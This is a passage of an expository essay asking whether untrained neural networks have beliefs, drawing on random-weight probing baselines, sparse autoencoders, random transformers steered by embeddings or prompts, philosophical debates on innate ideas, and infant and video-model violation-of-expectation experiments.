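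Researchers therefore need a random-weight baseline, which is the same probe trained on the states of a randomised copy of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a formal test of this. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs of people in a dead fish.) The test compares the trained model with 100 random copies:

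p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / 101

The paper applied it to BERT, an early Google language model, using probes that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The paper also tried to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small open model, and this time kept the trained embeddings in the random copies. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. A probe on the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%.

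Accuracy may also be too crude a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit both a probe and the labels it predicts, so a more complicated probe scores worse. Trained and randomly initialized models differ a lot on this measure.

### Splitting a state into features

A probe can find only the property that its builder looks for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features, which researchers then try to describe. It rebuilds each internal state x as a sum

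x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a fixed direction, one per feature, and each z says how active that feature is. Training reduces the error in the rebuilt state while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. The method assumes that a network packs more features into its states than the states have numbers, which is possible if only a few features are active at once.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, each state has 4,096 numbers and the autoencoder has 262,144 features, of which 32 are active on any token. They compared five versions of each model:

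| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step-0 | original random weights | original random weights |
| Re-randomised with embeddings | new random weights | new random weights |
| Re-randomised without embeddings | new random weights | trained |
| Noise control | trained | new noise every time a token occurs |

The new random weights had the same mean and spread as the trained weights they replaced. The re-randomised versions therefore keep at least this trace of training, and only the step-0 version is strictly an untrained network.

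To score a feature, the researchers had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe it from passages that activated it. Llama then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. On several other measures, such as the size of the features' activations, the step-0 version was less like the trained model than the re-randomised versions were. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because its weights are a different size. Some of the resemblance between "random" and trained models may therefore come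 from the spread of the trained weights.

### Features that follow a single token

Heap and colleagues expected the random models' features to be simpler, so they also measured how many different tokens activate each one. Suppose a share pᵢ of a feature's total activation falls on token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

which is 0 bits if one token accounts for everything and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In random models it stayed low, so most features kept responding to one token or a few, however deep the layer.

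The passages that most activated these features shared a token but differed in meaning. In a re-randomised model, a feature in layer 28 responded to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", the name of a Russian writer. One in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In the step-0 model, a feature responded to "trainers" whether they were coaches, training devices or shoes. Llama described it as partly about people who train others, which fits only some of the passages. By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model had a description about economics and business, although its three strongest examples all contained the word "Development".

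High entropy combined with a good description is better evidence that a feature is abstract than high entropy alone, because a feature that responds to unrelated tokens also has high entropy, as in the noise control. Some features of the trained model had both, but in the random models, descriptions tended to fit worse as features responded to more tokens.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

An autoencoder is itself a trained network, so some of the order it finds may come from the autoencoder rather than the language model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that randomising the autoencoder tests for a different source of misleading results than randomising the model does. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder. They used trained language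 models and restricted the autoencoder, for example by fixing its directions at random or letting them move only a limited distance from a random start.

The restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. These results are weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than they seem, because the restricted directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees. An autoencoder with one part completely fixed accounted for about 60% of the variation in the model's states, compared with 79% for one whose directions could move a little and 85% for an ordinary one.

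Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial states from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of these directions, although the rebuilt states captured 71% of the variation. The fourth, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. So even if an autoencoder produced a feature described as "true statements", we couldn't assume that the model's states contained that feature.

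### Why random weights keep the input readable

Text is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most passages. If we write the input to a layer as x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and D holds the features' directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder that could find the sparse features before the multiplication may also find them afterwards. In a real network, this holds only approximately because of the activation functions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made even plain noise look fairly sparse, so random layers may add some structure as well as preserve it. They leave open which effect matters more. In the noise control, which removes the recurring embeddings, the scores fall to chance.

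Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts produce different internal states, and they give a method for recovering the prompt from those states. Starting with the first token, the method tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the recorded state, then moves on to the next token. With probability one, this also works for a randomly initialised transformer. An untrained model's states therefore contain all the information in the text, including anything a probe might be used to detect.

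### A pattern that the output ignores

A small example shows how a probe can find something that makes no difference to the network. Let x₁ be 1 if a sentence contains "not" and x₂ be 1 if it ends in a question mark. Suppose a network's internal state consists of two numbers,

h₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ and h₂ = 0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Someone trains a probe to detect "not", and it learns to compute 2h₁ + h₂.

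| "Not" | Question mark | Internal state | Output | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.6, 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| no | yes | 0.2, −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.8, −0.1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The probe is right every time, but adding "not" never changes the output.

The example's weights make the two effects of "not" cancel exactly. In an ordinary random model, "not" would usually shift the output slightly and in an arbitrary way.

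Training doesn't necessarily remove such unused patterns. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still predict from the networks' states, with accuracy well above chance, whether a string contained a "c".

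### Four requirements for a belief-like state

A successful probe is weak evidence of belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

| Requirement | What it asks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about claims the model should be able to judge | True beliefs should help explain the model's success |
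| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, covers "and", "or" and "not", and survives rewording | Otherwise the model has no single view of the world |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for different subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves |
| Use | The model's output depends on it as actions depend on beliefs | Beliefs guide action |

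In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to distinguish true from false statements about animals, using states from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. On new statements, all four probes scored 1.0 with the trained weights. With random weights, they scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. The experiment covers only one model and one topic, but the difference is very large.

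Random BERT's states revealed whether a review was positive, but random Llama's states didn't reveal whether a statement was true. This is probably because a word like "awful" is a good clue to a bad review, while words like "shark", "fish" and "bird" can each appear in both true and false statements. A more complicated probe could memorise the right answer for every statement in a list, since each statement produces a different internal state, but the knowledge would then be in the probe.

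Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence, but they prefer to require accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success. One might object that a mind full of false beliefs still has beliefs. But an untrained model wouldn't meet the weaker standard either, because it has learned from no evidence.

The conclusion that an untrained model's states lack coherence rests on argument. "The cup is to the right of the dog" means the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup" and contradicts "The cup is not to the right of the dog", though it differs from the contradictory sentence by only one word. If an untrained model's states mostly follow the wording, as Heap and colleagues' features suggest, a simple probe will tend to treat the contradictory sentences as more alike than the equivalent ones. Trained models can fail on coherence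 too. Herrmann and Levinstein report that adding negated sentences to a set of common facts cut one type of probe's accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Bao and colleagues tested the random model only on statements about animals, so whether it represents truth uniformly across subjects also has to be settled by argument. If its states don't separate true from false statements about animals, it has no representation of truth that could carry over to cities. The "Stark" feature is uniform in a different sense, since it responds to the same token in the names of a town, a company and a superhero. That isn't evidence of a representation of truth, because a token is neither true nor false.

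To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation and check how the model's performance changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing a property from the internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a version that switches a statement's representation from true to false, which should make the model's answers worse. An untrained model already performs badly, so the test has little good performance to disrupt. Heap and colleagues had this problem when they replaced models' states with the autoencoders' reconstructions to measure how much the predictions suffered. The random models predicted text very badly either way, so the measure was meaningful only for the trained models. This result is experimental, but the conclusion that untrained models don't use a representation of truth rests on argument.

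Someone might still find a direction in an untrained model that changes its answers from "no" to "yes". Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where such an edit worked through a route the model didn't ordinarily use. Such a direction is easy to construct in an untrained model by subtracting the output weights for "no" from those for "yes". Moving the final internal state far enough in this direction makes "yes" more probable than "no" after any question, whatever the true answer.

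## Random networks that need only a prompt or new embeddings

It is easy to edit an untrained model's internal state so that it answers "yes" to every question. Researchers have also made networks with random inner layers do the harder tasks of adding numbers and matching parentheses, by changing only the inputs to those layers and how their outputs are decoded. If the random weights already contained these abilities, perhaps they also contain beliefs that someone could elicit.

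### Training only the embeddings

A transformer has a table of embeddings for tokens, another for positions in the text, and an output table that produces the logits. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained these three tables and left everything between them at its random starting values. Their main networks had two layers, a width of 1,024 and 25.2 million frozen weights.

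They tested the networks on four tasks. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers below 199 and gives the remainder after division by 199. In retrieval, it reads up to 30 marker-value pairs, then gives the value paired with one of the markers. In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers digit by digit. In the last task, it judges whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median accuracy on test examples over ten random draws.

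| Task | All three tables trained | Same, at width 16 | Only the output table | Only the two input tables | All but the position table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

Fully trained transformers of the same width did no better. Training only the output table is much like fitting a probe to a random network, and it didn't come close to a perfect score on any task.

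With new embeddings, the single unit that copied its first input can add or subtract while its weights stay frozen at 0.7 and −0.2. Its raw sum is 0.7x₁ − 0.2x₂. To add a and b, we can enter a/0.7 as x₁ and −5b as x₂, which makes the sum a + b. If we enter 5b as x₂ instead, the sum is a − b.

Zhong and Andreas's networks work in a similar way on a larger scale. Training the tables steers the internal states into a small part of the available space, where the frozen layers happen to compute what the task needs. For modular addition, the trained input table arranges the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks often do, so that adding is like moving the hand of a clock.

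The method works badly when a task needs more of the space. Zhong and Andreas had random transformers imitate other, smaller random transformers, and the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network went from 12 to 32. When the task was to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, a network with frozen layers learned 4.5% of them and a fully trained one learned 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen network of width 512 predicted the text about as well as a fully trained network of width 32. The stories it generated were largely grammatical but made little sense, with sentences like "Max wanted to keep himself."

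### A theorem about prompts

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026), Hsu and Lai proved that, with probability one, a randomly drawn transformer can approximate every function in a wide class without any trained tables, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. A soft prompt is a series of lists of numbers placed in front of the input instead of words. Longer prompts allow better approximations.

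The theorem covers a very simple network, with an embedding layer, one attention layer and an output layer, all random. Its input is a point on a smooth surface of limited size, and its output is a single number. The function must not jump, in the sense that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)^α

for some constant L and some α above 0 and at most 1. Whoever writes the prompt must also know the network's weights and the function's value, perhaps with some noise, at a sample of points.

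The proof uses a similarity between attention and an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This method estimates f(x) as a weighted average of the known values y₁, …, yₙ at the sample points x₁, …, xₙ:

estimate = (k₁y₁ + … + kₙyₙ) / (k₁ + … + kₙ), where kᵢ = e^(−(distance from x to xᵢ)² / 2h²)

The number h controls how quickly a sample point's influence fades with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights. For each sample point, Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find a prompt token that receives the right weight and contributes the value yᵢ. Because the network's weights are random, the equations have a solution with probability one.

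Suppose we want a network to tell land from sea along a line. We write 1 for land and −1 for sea, and our prompt lists sea at 0 km and land at 1 km. With h = 0.5, the estimate for a place at 0.25 km gives the sea point a weight of 0.88 and the land point a weight of 0.32. The weighted average is −0.46, which is closer to the value for sea.

"Training-free" here means that nobody adjusts any weights. The prompt still depends on data, and everything the system gets right about land and sea comes from the two values we put in the prompt. The random layer just averages them. The theorem doesn't apply to prompts in ordinary words, so it gives no reason to think that clever phrasing would get a correct answer out of an untrained language model.

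### Subnetworks and visual puzzles

Researchers were finding abilities in random networks before this. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. Zhong and Andreas recount that other researchers then found subnetworks that did about as well as a trained network even though the subnetworks' weights were still random. These researchers only chose which weights to remove, but a network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 subnetworks, so a good one's performance may come more from the search than from the random weights.

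Some networks described as untrained have also done substantially better than chance on visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where one has to pick the next picture in a sequence. A program draws new random weights before each puzzle, so nothing carries over from earlier ones. However, it then trains the network on the current puzzle's pictures before the network answers, so the network's success isn't evidence about what random weights can do on their own.

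### The old dispute over innate ideas

Philosophers have long argued about whether what experience draws out of a mind was already there. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy until the boy solves a geometry problem, then claims to have taught him nothing. René Descartes compared innate ideas to diseases that run in families, such as gout. Babies in these families are born with a disposition to get gout, though they don't have it in the womb.

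John Locke attacked such views in *No Innate Speculative Principles*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He argued that if a truth is innate in people merely because they are capable of knowing it, then every truth they could learn is innate, even if they never learn it. Both sides accept that people have this capacity, he said, so calling it innate knowledge is just a misleading way to describe it.

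Locke's objection also applies to random transformers. Zhong and Andreas write that when training only the embeddings succeeds, the random network "can already perform the target task" and only needs a suitable encoding. By the same reasoning, the network in Hsu and Lai's theorem can already compute every function in the class, because a suitable prompt exists for each.

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his reply to Locke written between 1703 and 1705, Gottfried Leibniz agreed that a bare capacity for an idea doesn't make it innate. But if the veins in a block of marble mark out the shape of Hercules, he argued, then Hercules is in a way innate in it, even if exposing him takes a lot of work. Leibniz held that ideas are innate in us as inclinations and not as actual thoughts, so even on his view, a network whose biases are like those veins needn't yet be thinking anything.

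In *The Idea of Innateness*, an essay first published in 1975, Stich (2011) turns Descartes's comparison into a definition. A person has a belief innately if it has been true since the beginning of their life that they have the belief or would have it at the appropriate age in the normal course of events.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as normal. Children normally come to believe that things fall when dropped, but it would be odd to call that belief innate. If we require that a child would acquire the belief in any physically possible circumstances, including a life without gravity, then probably no belief is innate. As a compromise, Stich suggests counting a belief as innate if a person would acquire it in any circumstances that gave them any beliefs at all. He leaves open whether any such beliefs exist.

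Untrained language models raise the same difficulty. If ordinary training is the normal course of events, an untrained model innately believes most of what it will learn, including that Paris is in France. But it doesn't innately believe that Paris is in France if we allow any possible training text, including text that places Paris in Spain. The sibling detector would stay symmetric whatever data it was trained on, but it can't represent that symmetry, let alone believe in it.

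Under Stich's definition, a belief can be innate even if the person doesn't hold it at birth, just as a baby can have an inherited disease without symptoms. So even if an untrained network met the definition, it might not believe anything yet.

### Believing a claim and its negation

Take one of Zhong and Andreas's networks that has learned modular addition and outputs 7 for 3 + 4. If we shift every row of its output table by one place, so that the row for 7 becomes the row for 8, the network outputs 8, and all its other answers are one too high as well. The frozen layers haven't changed. So if a network already believes whatever we can draw out of it, this one already believed both that 3 + 4 is 7 and that it is 8.

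Prompts lead to the same problem. If we swap the values for land and sea in the earlier example, the estimate for the place at 0.25 km changes from −0.46 to 0.46. The same random network would therefore believe both that the place is sea and that it is land. It would also hold contradictory beliefs about any other question we could put to it in this form.

People sometimes have contradictory beliefs too, but not about everything. If a system believed every claim and its negation, its beliefs wouldn't help us predict or explain what it does. It makes more sense to reject the assumption that a system already believes whatever we can draw out of it. A gullible child might believe whichever of two stories they hear first, but they don't believe either story before hearing it.

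A defender might compare the new embeddings to an interpreter. A Finnish accountant may need an interpreter to answer our questions about arithmetic, but the accountant does the arithmetic. The comparison is partly right, because the layers between the embeddings contribute to the computation. The input table gives "3" the same list of numbers whatever we add to it, so the table can't work out the sum by itself. When Zhong and Andreas tried a transformer whose attention only added up the preceding tokens, it got 18% on retrieval and 26% on decimal addition.

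But if an interpreter made all the accountant's answers one too high, we could find out, because the translation would clash with how the accountant counts change and fills in tax returns. The random layers do nothing else that would make the shifted table a mistranslation, so only the researchers' choice of task makes one table right and the other wrong.

### How easily must a belief come out?

Perhaps only what we can draw out easily counts as already believed. Leibniz suggested something like this when he wrote that innate truths are those on which the mind exercises its faculty in an "easy and natural" way. Locke had already objected to the idea that a principle is innate if people readily agree to it. He pointed out that people agree just as readily that white is not black and that a square is not a circle, so they would have "legions of innate propositions".

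Khalidi (2002), in *Nature and Nurture in Cognition*, judges how easily an ability is drawn out by comparing the information in the experience that draws it out with the information in the ability itself. If the experience contains much less information than the ability, it has triggered the ability rather than taught it. Flycatchers reared in isolation sing the same song as wild ones, so hearing other flycatchers can't have taught it to them. Socrates's questions, however, contained so many hints that the slave boy may have learned some geometry from them. Khalidi accepts that we have no precise way to measure this information, and that innateness comes in degrees.

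By this standard, embedding-only training looks like teaching. The parentheses task had the fewest trained numbers, 90,112, but its training used ten million labelled strings. In the memory test, the frozen network stored about 0.41 bits per trained number. At that rate, the tables for the parentheses task could store about 37,000 bits, far more than it takes to state the rule for balancing parentheses. The tables therefore probably had enough capacity to supply the rule, though this doesn't prove that they contain it.

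For soft prompts, we could measure ease by the prompt's length and the size of its numbers, both of which Hsu and Lai track. Some functions need longer prompts than others to reach the same accuracy. But the prompt with land and sea swapped is as long as the original, and the theorem sets the same limit on the size of its numbers.

Training time doesn't separate a claim from its negation either. In the parentheses task, the output rows for "balanced" and "unbalanced" start as random draws from the same distribution, so on average a network would take just as long to learn the task with the two labels swapped. Any one draw may favour the correct or the swapped labels by luck. Ease of training can show which distinctions a random network is ready to make, such as the one between balanced and unbalanced strings, but not which side it takes to be true.

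## Infants and an untrained video model on the same test of surprise

We can test which of two claims a system takes to be true, without teaching it anything, by showing it two events, one consistent with each claim, and comparing its reactions. Developmental psychologists do this with infants, who can't answer questions, and call it the violation-of-expectation test. In 2025, researchers at Meta gave a version of the test to a video model and to 20 untrained copies of it.

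### The rotating screen

The psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after someone covers it with a cloth. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the belief that objects continue to exist when out of view. But these infants may know where the toy is and be unable to combine lifting the cloth with grasping the toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman therefore devised a test that required only looking (*Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 1985).

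Twenty-one infants, on average about five and a half months old, sat facing a wooden screen that swung up from the floor like a drawbridge. The screen first swung back and forth through 180 degrees with nothing in its way. This continued until each infant was looking for half as long as at the start, which took about seven trials. Psychologists call this decline habituation. The experimenters then put a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the full 180 degrees as though the box weren't there, then swung back to reveal the box intact. (The experimenters used a one-way mirror to switch the infant's view between two identical stages, one without a box.)

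The infants had already seen the 180-degree swing many times. If they forgot about the box once it was out of view, the shorter swing should have interested them more because it was new. Instead, they looked longer at the 180-degree swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that the infants expected the hidden box to stop the screen. That expectation requires knowing that the box is still there and that one solid object can't pass through another.

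The infants might have found the longer swing more interesting, so the researchers tested 22 other infants with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing. These infants showed no overall preference. Those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it, but only on the first pair of trials.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger infants. The effect appeared at four and a half months, but at three and a half months only in infants who habituated quickly.

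### Surprise or preference?

Infants may look longer at an event for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is possible. Marshall Haith, an early critic, suggested that some of the results might come from brief afterimages of the hidden object. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, gave a more detailed alternative. They modelled looking time as

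looking time = L ± S ± B ± P

where L is the infant's general level of looking. We add S if the screen moves differently from how it moved during habituation and subtract S if it moves the same way. B works in the same way for the presence of the box. We add P if the event is impossible and subtract it if the event is possible. For infants habituated to the 180-degree swing without a box,

impossible event = L − S + B + P

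possible event = L + S + B − P

difference = 2P − 2S

Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if impossibility surprises them (P is positive), but also if they prefer the familiar movement (S is negative). The difference in looking time is 8 seconds when P is 4 seconds and S is 0, and also when P is 0 and S is −4 seconds. Infants often prefer a familiar event when they haven't finished taking it in.

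To separate the two explanations, Bogartz and colleagues habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events, then showed every infant four events. They concluded that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times and impossibility had no effect. In a second experiment with 52 infants, infants given fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement.

This explanation doesn't fit the 1985 control experiment well. A preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared when the box stood beside the screen, but infants showed none overall. Other experiments leave out habituation. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe one in which a hand released a box either on a platform or in midair beside it, and the box stayed where it was. Infants of four and a half months looked longer when the box floated than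 when it rested on the platform, but not if the hand kept hold of it. Later experiments found similar results with hidden objects, also without habituation.

Psychologists still disagree about the method as a whole. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that researchers should stop relying on it because it rests on too many questionable assumptions. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it against his criticism. Margoni and colleagues also defend it, but accept that longer looking alone can't establish an expectation and that researchers must check each result against simpler explanations. They argue that the simpler explanations proposed so far don't adequately account for the findings they were meant to explain.

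The best summary of the looking-time evidence is *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at new but expected events than at the last familiar one. Habituation increased only the response to novelty, and only the response to unexpected events varied with age (it was smaller in older infants). If infants were reacting only to visual novelty, the same factors should affect both responses, so this is good evidence that they respond to something else too. The true effect may be smaller than 2.1 seconds, because one of two tests suggested that some studies with weak results were never published. Pooling separate studies also gives weaker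 evidence than having many laboratories run the same experiment to a plan fixed in advance.

Measurements of infants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, have given mixed results. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, showed infants aged 9 to 10 months pictures of expected and unexpected outcomes involving actions, numbers and objects. The infants' pupils responded about equally to both. However, only 21 of the 65 infants provided enough data, and brain recordings from a partly overlapping group did differ between the two. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* found that the pupils of 18-month-olds responded when a hidden object went against expectation, but those of 10-month-olds didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that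 infants half that age expect hidden objects to persist, unless pupil size is a less sensitive measure than looking time.

Brain scans of adults offer indirect support for the method. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) showed adults events designed for infants. Early visual areas responded equally to expected and unexpected events, but areas involved in goal-directed attention responded more to the unexpected ones. So the response to unexpected events isn't purely visual, at least in adults.

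### What newborns expect

Even if five-month-olds expect hidden objects to persist, they may have learned this. They have been awake for well over a thousand hours and have seen many things disappear and come back. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a similar result at two and a half months. A ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall, and the infants looked longer when the screen lifted to reveal the ball on the far side of the wall. But these infants had also had weeks of experience. Only newborns are nearly comparable to an untrained network, and even their brains have developed for months in the womb.

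Studies of newborns' vision have mostly used objects that are only partly hidden. In the standard experiment, a rod moves back and forth behind a block that covers its middle. Four-month-olds then look longer at a broken rod than at a whole one, as though they had taken the hidden rod to be whole. Slater and colleagues (1996) report that newborns don't respond this way, though newly hatched chicks do in a comparable test. Johnson, Davidow and colleagues (2008), in *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition*, write that newborns perceive only the visible surfaces of such objects.

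Newborns may fail partly because they see poorly. *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants* (Valenza, Leo and Simion, 2006) used stroboscopic motion, in which an object appears to jump between positions, and found that infants about three days old perceived a partly covered object as a single unit. *Early development of object unity* (Valenza, 2011) concludes that this ability is present from birth under the right conditions. But even these positive results don't show object permanence. The ends of a partly hidden rod stay in view and move together, so an infant can connect them without tracking anything out of sight. In the rotating-screen test, the whole box is hidden when the screen reaches it.

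There is better evidence that newborns predict sounds. Bianco, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Human newborns form musical predictions based on rhythmic but not melodic structure*, played piano melodies by Bach to 49 sleeping newborns, none more than two days old, and recorded their brain activity. A statistical model scored how surprising each note was, the way a language model's loss scores the next token, so less probable notes got higher scores. The researchers scored timing and pitch separately. The timing scores helped predict the newborns' brain activity during the real melodies, but not during versions with shuffled notes and timing. The pitch scores didn't help. The improvement from the timing scores was reliable but tiny, about 0.002 in the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

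These newborns probably began the experiment without expectations about Bach's rhythms. Timing scores from a model that had learned only from the experiment's own melodies worked about as well as scores from one that had also learned from some 900 other pieces. Bianco and colleagues therefore think the newborns picked up the rhythms quickly as they listened. If so, they were born with an ability to form expectations, which is closer to a network's ability to learn than to a belief.

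Newborns' hearing is also trained before birth. Fetuses can tell sounds apart and remember them, and from about 35 weeks of pregnancy their heart rate and movements change in response to music. They are exposed to the rhythms of their mother's heartbeat and walking, but the womb muffles differences in pitch. This may be why newborns in the experiment responded to rhythm but not melody.

A response to a surprising sound may not require a prediction. Nerve cells respond less and less to a repeated sound, so a different sound may cause a stronger response just because it stimulates cells whose responses haven't weakened. *Critical Review on the Development and Evolution of Beat Perception* treats a response to a missing sound that was expected as stronger evidence of prediction, since silence can't stimulate those cells. Rambosson, Benis and colleagues (2025), in *The origins of time*, reviewed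 eight studies of how infants' brains respond to violations of timing and concluded that the responses probably combine simple reactions to sound with early forms of prediction.

### Twenty untrained copies

A video model's builders can test it with no experience at all. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used V-JEPA, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of videos. One part of it, the encoder, turns video frames into lists of numbers. Another part, the predictor, receives the numbers for the early frames and outputs numbers for the later ones. The researchers measure the model's "surprise" as the distance between these and the encoder's numbers for the frames that actually follow:

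surprise = |predicted₁ − actual₁| + |predicted₂ − actual₂| + …

The model's surprise is averaged over each whole video. The model gets a pair of videos right if its average surprise is greater for the impossible one, so chance is 50%. The table compares 20 untrained copies with five copies trained on instructional videos, such as cooking lessons. IntPhys and GRASP are collections of computer-generated videos, and InfLevel contains real ones.

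| Test | Untrained copies | Trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 51.4% | 85.7% |
| IntPhys, continuous motion | 51.2% | 86.3% |
| GRASP, object permanence | 54.1% | 70.7% |
| GRASP, gravity | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| GRASP, support | 58.4% | 98.1% |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 52.5% | 72.1% |

On some other tests, including those for solidity and collisions, training made no significant difference.

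Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Models trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% right on every property tested in IntPhys. A newborn is awake for about that long in its first two or three weeks, so infants' success at two and a half months needn't be innate. The comparison is loose, however, because the models watched those 128 hours repeatedly, for the equivalent of 30 years.

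### How an untrained network beats chance

The untrained copies did slightly better than chance on every test in the table, and noticeably better on the support test. An invented example shows how this can happen without any expectation. Each film begins with either a ball rolling behind a screen or an empty stage, and ends when the screen drops. Suppose the untrained model's surprise is 6 if a ball is in view at the end and 5 if not, whatever happened earlier. The trained model's surprise is 1 if the end fits the beginning and 4 if it doesn't.

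| Beginning | End | Possible? | Untrained surprise | Trained surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | yes | 6 | 1 |
| ball | empty | no | 5 | 4 |
| empty | empty | yes | 5 | 1 |
| empty | ball | no | 6 | 4 |

We compare the two films that begin with a ball, then the two that begin with an empty stage. The trained model gets both pairs right. The untrained model gets the empty-stage pair right and the ball pair wrong, so it scores 50%. If the test contained three empty-stage pairs for every ball pair, the untrained model would score 75%, even though it would still respond only to the ball at the end of a film.

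IntPhys limits such cues because a simulator aligns the videos in each pair pixel by pixel. If the untrained copies had guessed independently on each of the 60 pairs per property, their scores would typically have differed from the average by about 6.5 percentage points. On object permanence, they differed by only about 1 point, probably because a cue that gave the right answer for one pair gave the wrong answer for its counterpart, as in the table.

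GRASP's designers meant models to judge its videos one at a time, so the pairs match less closely, and Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could exploit irrelevant differences between the paired videos. On the support property, untrained networks' scores typically varied by about 10 points from one random draw to another. The researchers also chose, for each property, the number of early frames that gave the best score, so even an untrained network had several chances to do well by luck.

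InfLevel's gravity test gives a clear example of an irrelevant difference between possible and impossible videos. Someone drops an object into a container that may or may not have a bottom, and the test requires memory because only an earlier scene shows which. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos so that every container counted as having a bottom, the untrained networks' scores rose sharply. In the possible videos, the object now dropped into the container and nothing more happened, whereas in the impossible ones it fell through and bounced on the table, which is harder to predict with or without any knowledge of containers.

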